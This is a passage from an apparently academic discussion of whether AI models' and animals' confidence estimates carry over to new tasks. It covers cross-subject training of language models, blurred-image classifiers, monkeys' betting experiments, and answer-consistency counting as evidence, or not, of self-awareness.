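The same study suggests that training on more subjects helps the estimate carry over. Models trained to compare questions from only one subject improved little or not at all on the others, and some got worse, such as a model trained on trivia and tested on mathematics. Models trained on all three subjects generally improved on the new subjects.

An engineer could do the same for an image classifier by adding blurred, dark and noisy photographs to the training data. The classifier would then probably be less confident on blurred photographs and pass a test that uses blur, but blur would no longer be a new kind of input for it. With enough variety in training, it is hard to find any photograph that counts as new, so passing reflects the training set as much as the system.

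This applies to animals too. The monkeys in the betting experiment practised on several perceptual tasks before the memory task, and they needed extensive training to bet sensibly. People rarely need training in the laboratory, but as children they were asked "Are you sure?" for years. If broad training makes a machine's success uninformative, a critic has to explain why the same isn't true of a monkey's. One possible answer is that the monkeys went from judging what they saw to judging what they remembered, a bigger step than going from clear photographs to blurred ones.

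A signal can also transfer widely because it is simple. Counting how often a model repeats an answer works for trivia, law or medicine without any training, and the counting program needs no information about the subject. This method fails when the model repeats a popular misconception every time, much as an ensemble fails when its members share an error. Some psychologists think human confidence also reflects how consistently an answer comes to mind. If they are right, people's confidence may carry over between tasks for the same reason.

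Transfer is good evidence against a rule tied to particular stimuli but weak evidence of self-awareness. As Langland-Hassan notes, a sense that a trial is hard would also transfer. A few lines of code that count repeated answers transfer even more quickly.
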